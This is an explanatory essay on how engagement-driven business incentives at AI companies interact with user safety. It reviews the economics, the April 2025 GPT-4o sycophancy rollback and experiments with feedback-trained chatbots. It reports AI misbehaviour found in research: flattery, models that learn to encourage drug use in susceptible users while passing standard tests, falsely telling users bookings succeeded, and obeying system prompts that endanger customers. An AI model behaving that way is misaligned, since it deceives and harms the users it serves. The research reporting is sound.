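# Engagement and safety incentives in commercial AI companies: when they conflict and when they coincide

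## What are engagement and safety, and what does each do to an AI company's profit?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and images and can answer questions, write software or hold a conversation. Most people use these models through a chatbot. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, and that roughly one in twelve paid.

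An AI company usually gains when people use its product more. It also has reasons to keep the product safe, namely the convictions of its staff, its reputation, the threat of lawsuits and the demands of regulators. Whether these reasons conflict with the goal of increasing use or favour the same decision depends on how the company earns its money and the type of harm at stake.

### Engagement and its measures

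Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by daily active users (the number of different people who use the product on a given day), messages sent, time spent, and retention (the share of users who come back or renew a subscription after a given time). These measures can diverge, because a person who asks a chatbot one question each morning and a person who talks to it for six hours a day each count as one daily active user. OpenAI counts someone as a weekly active user if they have sent a message in the past seven days.

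*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI came to track engagement, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and in October 2025 an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

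OpenAI describes its aims a little differently. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The two accounts are compatible, since both emphasize returning users. Return visits are probably a better sign of usefulness than hours spent, but a high return rate doesn't show whether people come back because the chatbot solved their problem or because they have grown dependent on it.

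### Two kinds of safety

User harm is damage to the person using the product, such as a reinforced delusion, emotional dependence or bad medical advice. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a model to harm others, for example in a cyberattack. A malfunction can fit either category, because an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer with little supervision) might delete its user's files or somebody else's.

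Engagement bears most directly on user harm, because the more hours people spend with a product, the more they are exposed to any harm it can do. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, cites OpenAI's estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and about 0.07% show signs consistent with psychosis or mania. Given the number of users at the time, the second group came to about 490,000 people.

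None of these figures shows that the chatbot caused the trouble. The same report cites studies in which existing vulnerabilities lead to heavier use, and it finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition. But even if the whole correlation came from vulnerable people seeking out the product, the heaviest users would still include unusually many people whom a bad answer could hurt.

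Misuse risk depends mainly on a model's capability, meaning how hard a task it can do, and on who has access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and notes that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use such systems. One competent attacker can do more damage in a few sessions than a million ordinary users. Doubling the time existing customers spend with a chatbot would therefore hardly change this risk, although doubling the number of customers would presumably admit some more attackers.

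### How a company builds a chatbot and earns money from it

Developers first train a base model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then shape the model's behaviour in a second stage, called post-training. In one common method, people judge the model's responses, and developers convert those judgments into a reward signal, a score used to make some responses more likely and others less likely. Engineers then combine one or more models with a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content, and release the product. They collect feedback and issue updates, often after an A/B test, in which they give two versions to different users and compare the results. Users' reactions can therefore influence the product through both the reward signal and the choice between finished versions.

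Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but that cost does not grow with use. The serving cost, which is what the company pays for the computing to answer requests, rises with each message a customer sends. A chatbot generates each answer afresh, whereas a website stores a page once and sends out copies for almost nothing per view. Reasoning systems use even more computing because they work through intermediate steps before they reply.

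Published prices give a rough idea of what a request costs to serve, though OpenAI's own costs may be lower or higher. Developers who build on OpenAI's models pay by the token, a fragment of a word. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about 0.08 cents. If the model first produced 10,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, the same request would cost about 1.3 cents. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that more than 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or roughly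 100 messages per weekly user per month. Even at the lower of the two costs per request, that many messages would cost around $2 million a day.

Heavy use can therefore lose money. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it much more than expected (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of delivering its services) went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. While chips are short, answering a free user also takes up capacity that could have served a paying one. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance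 chief, Friar (2026), called computing power the scarcest resource in AI.

The company has several kinds of income to offset these costs, and the value of an extra message differs between them. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage fees from developers and, since early 2026, advertising to people on the free tier.

### A formula for profit per user

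A simple formula puts these pieces together. It is an illustration, and no company is known to use it:

**expected monthly profit per user = s·p + (r − c)·m − h**

- *s* is the chance that the user renews a subscription, and *p* is its monthly price.
- *m* is the number of messages the user sends in the month.
- *r* is the revenue each message brings in, from advertising or usage fees, and *c* is the serving cost per message.
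- *h* is the part of expected harm that the company itself pays for, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation.

In an example with invented numbers, a subscriber pays $20 a month and has a 90% chance of renewing. Messages bring in no revenue of their own, each costs 2 cents to answer, and *h* is 50 cents. At 100 messages a month, the company expects to earn $18 − $2 − $0.50, or $15.50. At 1,000 messages, answering costs $20, so the company expects to lose $2.50.

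A company deciding whether to change its product cares about the difference the change would make. With prices and serving cost fixed, and Δ standing for "the change in", that difference is

**p·Δs + (r − c)·Δm − Δh**

Engagement affects profit through the first two terms, which can have opposite signs. If a new feature leads the subscriber above to send 100 more messages, it adds $2 in serving cost and must raise the chance of renewal by ten percentage points to break even. When a developer pays by use and *r* exceeds *c*, every extra message adds profit, whether or not it increases loyalty.

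The formula leaves out the cost of training, the new customers that a popular product attracts, and the weight that investors put on user numbers. It also covers only one month, which is enough to sort out which incentives agree and which conflict, but it understates the value of retention, since a subscriber who renews now may keep paying for years. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) presents a fuller mathematical model, in which a chatbot's choices about advertising affect whether users stay and whether they later subscribe.

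In the last term, *h* is usually smaller than the total harm. The remainder is an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the company whose decision caused it. If a product causes $3 of expected harm per user per month and the company pays 50 cents of that, the externality is $2.50. Some of it may fall on the company's own customers, when a user suffers but never sues or cancels, and some falls on strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system used to make non-consensual intimate images, which cause the victim psychological and social harm that the developer's accounts do not include. The report argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and adds that it remains unclear how well existing liability law fits AI.

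### Four combinations

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that developers control an assistant's behaviour, memory and engagement settings, while users cannot inspect the training data or the tests. The effect of a change on profit is therefore a reasonable first guide to whether the company will make it, though a company may forgo profit out of conviction. In the table, "risk" means all expected harm, whoever bears it.

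| | Risk rises | Risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Profit rises** | A company trains its chatbot to flatter people, and more of them renew. | A safety check hands a suspicious request to a less capable model, which is also cheaper to run. |
| **Profit falls** | Subscribers on a flat fee spend many more hours with a chatbot, which adds to serving cost and makes some of them dependent. | A company delays a release for more testing, and customers go to a less cautious rival. |

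People who say engagement conflicts with safety are usually thinking of flattering chatbots. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) argues that friendliness drives engagement and revenue, as it does on social media, and can harm vulnerable users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that developers lack incentives to curb sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree beyond what the facts justify, because it encourages adoption and engagement. The standard example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI takes the opposite view of its business as a whole, that people stay subscribed long term if the product really helps them. In the formula, both sides expect engagement to raise profit through *s*, the chance of renewal, but they disagree about what raises *s*, which experiments can test.

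Extra use is less reliably profitable for a chatbot company than for a social media company. A site that shows advertisements beside pages that cost almost nothing to deliver earns more from nearly every extra minute. A chatbot company may lose money on an extra hour of use (a negative *r − c*), in which case the hour helps only if it makes the customer more likely to stay or to start paying. If it does neither, the company has a financial reason to discourage the long sessions that also worry psychiatrists.

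The delayed release is a conflict between profit and safety, but it doesn't necessarily involve engagement. If the tests concern cyberattacks, the company releases its product later and perhaps makes it less capable, but the danger has little to do with how attached users are to the product.

A practice can also move from one cell to another. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. If courts make companies pay for such harms, *h* grows, and a flattering chatbot that was profitable may start to lose money even if people like it just as much.

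## How does the pursuit of engagement change a model's behaviour?

A developer can make a chatbot flattering without intending to, by rewarding the responses that users like or by releasing whichever version brings more users back. A business that builds a product on another company's model can also change the model's behaviour by writing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Meta and a mental-health start-up have published tests of the first two methods on live products. The most alarming results come from simulations, which are harder to apply to real users.

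### Users' reactions as a reward signal

In ordinary post-training, paid annotators judge responses according to written guidelines. User reactions are free to the company and reflect what customers enjoy, but most people never leave one. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a response would get a good reaction. They use its predictions as the reward in training, which reinforces anything that raises the predicted reaction, whether accuracy, warmth or agreement with a mistaken user.

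The companion app Chai used a simple form of this method. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, with records of how many more messages the user sent, whether they asked for a different response, and any star rating they gave. Chai generated several responses each time and showed the user the one with the highest predicted score, without changing the chatbot itself. It then compared retention with and without this selection.

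*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test on Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Users can put a heart on a response, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts partly because they are linked with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day responses that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then produced three versions of the chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

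| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because Meta assigned users to the versions at random, the extra weight almost certainly caused the extra hearts. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell in both heart-trained versions. People rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. The team's attempt to filter such cases out of the training data made little difference.

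Training on heart reactions made the chatbot favour messages that sounded like goodbyes, because users often leave a heart on the last message of a conversation. In one example, it answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Although hearts correlate with retention, training on them taught the chatbot to cut conversations short. Training on a proxy for engagement therefore doesn't reliably make a chatbot prolong conversations, because the effect depends on which behaviour the proxy rewards.

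The live test measured only hearts. A 28% increase means that 0.128% of responses received a heart instead of 0.1%, and Han and colleagues did not report whether people used the chatbot more or were any worse off.

Meta has also run a longer programme with engagement as its stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on those rankings supplied the main training signal. To select training examples, the team used two further models that predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. After the public launch, the team tested eight new versions on users for seven days each. Seven of them raised engagement,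 by up to 8.8% in breadth (how many people used the characters, and how regularly) and up to 19.4% in depth (how much they used them). Some of the increase came from new features such as image generation.

Several of the changes in behaviour look like clear improvements. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of responses that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Refusals of users' harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5% across the whole programme. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which is harder to interpret. The team's main response metrics include emoji, preachy tone and false refusals, but not sycophancy or emotional dependence. Although safety classifiers and adversarial testers checked each version before release, the published results can't show how much of the added positivity was flattery.

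On prompts from real users, the reward model rated the twelfth version's responses higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the chatbot's reward-model score without making it more appealing to users. Nie and colleagues responded by treating win rates above 65% as a warning sign. The A/B test revealed this failure because people used the product less, so it would not have revealed a version that people enjoyed but that harmed some of them.

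### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

It would be unethical to train a chatbot on vulnerable people to find out how badly it would treat them, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other models played the users and rated its responses. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

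The simulated users fell into four groups. Some wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them. Some were undecided about doing something risky. Others asked political questions and liked answers that agreed with them. The last group wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, and they could not see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful habits, played down the risks, agreed with extreme political views and told users their bookings had gone through.

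In a second version of the drug-use setting, Williams and colleagues made only a small share of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred good advice. Even when the susceptible group was 2% of the population, the trained chatbot recognised its members from hints in their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible answers. Its results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's, an example of how averages over many users can hide harm to a few.

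The team also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot began to talk customers out of the trip instead, which is harder to notice.

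This experiment is now two years old and used small models. Its main limitation is that the researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the results show what training does with such ratings but not how often real people give them. Real feedback is also much sparser. If 2% of users left hearts at the rate Meta observed, their hearts would appear on about one response in 50,000. At the 2.5 billion messages a day that ChatGPT handled in mid-2025, that would still be some 50,000 hearts daily. Scarcity alone is therefore unlikely to protect a large service, though nobody has shown that a reward model would detect so faint a pattern among all the other reactions.

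El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. The prompts told the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two texts, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the winning texts. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the trained models' output for false or harmful content.

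The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of five percentage points means the audience chose the trained model's text over the original model's 55% of the time.

| Task and behaviour | Model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Texts with the behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
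| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training methods. One method gave Llama a sales gain of 6.3 points with a 5.7% relative rise in misrepresentation, and the other gave it 5.9 points with a 14.0% rise. The relative increases also start from low rates, so Qwen's increase in the sales task amounts to about four more misleading pitches across 1,024 products.

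Competition nearly tripled Qwen's disinformation on social media but reduced Llama's. The increases in sales misrepresentation and populist election rhetoric are more robust, because they recurred when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and education instead of by biography. In that repeat, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

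In one check, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so the gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to humans. The check does not show whether the winning descriptions were the misleading ones. Real customers can also return a product or leave a bad review, which the simulated audience could not.

### Choosing between versions with A/B tests

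A company could remove every user rating from training and still select for engagement. Its engineers produce several new versions of a chatbot, perhaps to improve its coding or memory, and the company releases whichever does best in A/B tests. If one version happens to agree with people a little more, and they come back more often, it has an advantage in the tests unrelated to coding or memory. The engineers then build the next set of versions from it. Over time, the released versions become better at bringing people back, even if nobody trained them to do so.

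This effect is arguably weak, because A/B tests supply little information. A decision to release or drop an update carries at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Choosing one of eight candidates carries three bits. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, so A/B tests of those updates would have supplied roughly 5 to 15 bits. The training that Han and colleagues describe ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples, and each example moved the chatbot towards the best of four responses. Choosing one of four carries up to two bits, so the training supplied at most about 2.5 million. Much of that information was repetitive, and only part of it concerned hearts, but it was still far more than the A/B tests would have supplied. A/B tests can favour one existing tendency over another, but a few bits a year can't build an elaborate strategy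 that none of the candidates already shows.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Counting bits measures how precisely a company can steer a model's behaviour, but one imprecise choice can still do a lot of damage. If one of a few candidate models already flatters people, the company can release it to hundreds of millions of them with a single decision.

Selection also gets stronger if the company tests more candidates, tests them more often, or designs them to raise the measure it is tracking, and stronger still if it can predict the result without involving users. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests of ten earlier chatbot versions. They suggest using the score, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety, to stop releases that users would like less.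 A company could also use it to compare thousands of candidates offline and send only the most likeable to an A/B test. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict this way.

In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) applied several of these improvements together to Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. AI agents read recent conversations, looked for patterns associated with users leaving, and wrote up to three new sets of instructions for the chatbot. Clinical experts reviewed the instructions, and the company tested the approved sets on users for about 48 hours, then kept whichever had the highest next-day retention. One run of the agents cost about $66 and took an hour, much less time than the test on users.

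The measured improvements from eight cycles compounded to a 29.4% gain in next-day retention. That figure is too high, because candidates often win noisy tests partly by luck. When Zhu and colleagues corrected for this, the estimate fell to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Only two of the eight cycles produced a statistically convincing result on their own.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of what makes selection strong. Suppose the true effects of the candidates and the errors of the tests both follow normal distributions. The average gain from releasing the best-scoring of *n* candidates is then

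**μ + Eₙ · τ² / √(τ² + s²)**

- *μ* is the average true effect of a candidate, compared with the current version.
- *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects.
- *s* is the standard error of a test.
- *Eₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0 for one candidate and about 0.85 for three.

For Ash, *μ* was 1.02%, *τ* was 1.88% and *s* averaged 3.05%. With these values, three candidates per cycle would give an average gain of about 1.9%. More than half of that is *μ*, which reflects the agents' skill at writing instructions that raise retention. Three random changes, with *μ* at zero, would gain about 0.8% per cycle. A single random change, released only if it beat the current version, would gain about 0.4%. Over eight cycles, the agents' candidates would gain roughly 16% in total, compared with 3% for single random changes. Ordinary A/B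 testing is probably closer to the lower figure, and it will move towards the higher one as companies automate the writing of candidates.

In the fifth cycle of this selection, the winning change to Ash, which the team labelled "Honest over agreeable", raised measured retention by 5.1%. Ash's final instructions are to give practical help when someone asks for it, to drop a subject when asked, and to avoid finding hidden emotional meaning in everyday complaints. A change towards honesty can evidently also raise retention, at least among people who came for help with their mental health.

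The fourth cycle shows why the company needed to check more than retention. A candidate meant to make the chatbot briefer did acceptably on retention, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, against 2.72% for the current version. It could not be selected because a rule barred any candidate that got worse on sycophancy or safety. The increase in sycophancy was unintended, and a company that looked only at retention would have had no reason to notice it.

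Slingshot AI sells Ash, the chatbot it studied, and the experiment didn't measure whether users' mental health improved. The team defends using retention as a stand-in for improvement because people who used Ash more tended to report a greater reduction in depression symptoms. That correlation could arise if people who are getting better find it easier to keep using the app.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

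The best-documented failure at a major company involved both a reward based on user feedback and a choice between model versions. OpenAI gave its explanation a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported what employees had seen.

OpenAI trains each update on a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably made the problem worse.

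Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Members of the team thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

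The checks that could stop a release mostly covered misuse by malicious users. OpenAI used evaluations of the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to track progress. The managers therefore had to weigh good test scores and a successful A/B test against the impressions of some experienced colleagues. They chose to release HH, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the business had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious reports, including one from a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions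 to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, GG, dated from late March, and Altman counted it among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, a month before HH, Altman had also begun to receive strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The rollback removed the most obvious flattery, but some of the sycophancy remained.

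OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the problem was hard to measure. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgment, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. This was the right lesson, since the testers had noticed what the metrics had not shown. But Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

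It remains uncertain how much each change contributed. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which agrees with the company's account. But OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal, like the one Meta ran for hearts. It has not released the A/B results either, so outsiders can't tell how much more often people returned to HH, or whether flattery was the reason. The episode does show that a version with a serious behavioural fault can win an A/B test at a leading company, and that the company can give that win more weight than a warning from its own experts.

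### Instructions from the business that deploys the model

Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a shopping assistant on a retailer's website. The retailer pays the developer for access and writes the model's instructions, known as the system prompt, which can include recommending expensive products or avoiding anything that might put a buyer off. These instructions don't retrain the model, so its response depends on how the developer trained it to handle conflicts between the business and the customer.

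Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested eight models on conflicts between profit and the customer's welfare. They wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, the more profitable products were also more likely to hurt the customer, and the system prompt stated the profit on every product. They ran each scenario at five levels of commercial pressure. The lowest was a neutral instruction to assist the customer. The highest was an instruction to treat revenue as the only metric and leave out any caveats that might delay a purchase.

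One AI model played the customer and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation from 1, if the model had protected the customer, to 10, if it had fully complied with the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. These are the rates under the strongest pressure:

| Model | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% |
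| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% |
| Mistral Large | 26% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% |

In one failure, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. In another, Gemini 3 Pro identified a cleaning product as a potentially lethal mixture in its written reasoning but recommended it anyway.

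Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best performer, so it could have favoured Claude models. However, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also rated 450 conversations, and both gave Claude models about the same advantage. Human ratings of 100 conversations also agreed closely with the judge's. The differences between models therefore look real, and the two lowest rates show that a model can protect the customer even when given strong commercial instructions.

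The title refers to the further finding that no model became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew from minor to life-threatening. Five of the eight scored worse in the more dangerous scenarios. This may partly reflect the scoring, because a judge could give the same evasive answer a worse mark when a life is at stake. Even allowing for that, the models showed no sign of the extra caution one would hope for.

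The percentages don't estimate how often real shop assistants endanger people, because the simulated customers were designed to draw out failures, all the conversations were in English, and few businesses would presumably put "revenue is the only metric" in writing. But milder wording did not always prevent serious failures. Grok 4.1, told only to help customers and to highlight the premium range where appropriate, coached a health influencer to promote a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin. Under the neutral instructions, which explicitly put customer safety first, Mistral Large offered to help a 19-year-old deceive their parents about a trip to Syria, so commercial pressure can't explain that failure. How common such conversations are in practice depends on what businesses write in their system prompts, which they rarely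 publish.

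## Do users prefer behaviour that harms them?

Training on users' ratings, or releasing whichever version brings more people back, harms users only if they like things that are bad for them. Good evidence shows that many people like flattery when they receive it. The evidence that flattery leaves the average user worse off is weaker, and the main experiments did not test whether it keeps people using a chatbot for months.

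This question is hard to answer partly because "prefer" has more than one meaning. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks a chatbot who was right. Her immediate preference is for the answer she likes best as she reads it. Her considered preference is for the answer she would stand by later, once she had calmed down and knew that the chatbot tends to agree with everyone. Her welfare is how her life goes as a result, including whether she and her sister make up.

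A thumbs-up records immediate preference. A renewed subscription probably comes closer to considered preference, although people also renew out of habit or dependence, and neither measures welfare. An agreeable answer isn't always a failure. A user who complains about her sister might decide on reflection that she had wanted comfort that evening and could think about her sister's side the next day.

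### Flattering answers to people in the wrong

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested immediate preference directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They began by measuring how often 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three datasets:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a reply from a Reddit user or a professional columnist
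- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community decided that they had
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The models also sided with 51% of the forum posters and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

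The forum result is less striking than it sounds. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the models were told to answer these posts with one of two verdicts, so choosing at random would have cleared half of the posters. The results from the advice requests are better evidence because they compare models with people on the same questions.

The preprint also reported two preregistered experiments (the team had publicly planned the analysis in advance). In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the community against them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings were with the flattering answers than with the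 critical ones.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

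The journal version, published in *Science* in March 2026, adds a third experiment with 801 people. Participants trusted an answer more if they thought a human had written it, but flattery swayed their judgement just as much when they thought the answer came from an AI.

Because the team assigned people to the answers at random, the flattery almost certainly caused these differences. However, the team compared a chatbot that tells people they are right with one that tells them they are wrong. There was no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. The 13% difference may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. The figure also comes from a survey question, and Cheng's team did not observe whether anyone came back.

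The harm to judgement is clearest in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had already decided that the person was at fault. When people brought their own conflicts, nobody knew who had really been in the wrong, and some of those who felt more justified may have been right. The experiments measured immediate preference and intentions that plausibly affect welfare, but not considered preference. Participants in the live chats gave their ratings before learning that the researchers had fixed the chatbot's opinion in advance. Asking them again afterwards would have been an easy way to test whether they still preferred the flattering version.

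### Trials lasting several weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the missing neutral version and followed some users for three weeks. In one of its five studies, 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. So a majority preferred flattery to a neutral alternative, at least after three exchanges with each, but nearly half of the participants would not get their first choice from a company that flattered everyone.

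For the three-week trial, the team assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot rated satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people with the neutral one. They also became almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as close friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

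The drop in social satisfaction is evidence about welfare from a randomised comparison. But it was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. If the effect is real and lasts, it could matter a good deal across hundreds of millions of users. Three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow or fade.

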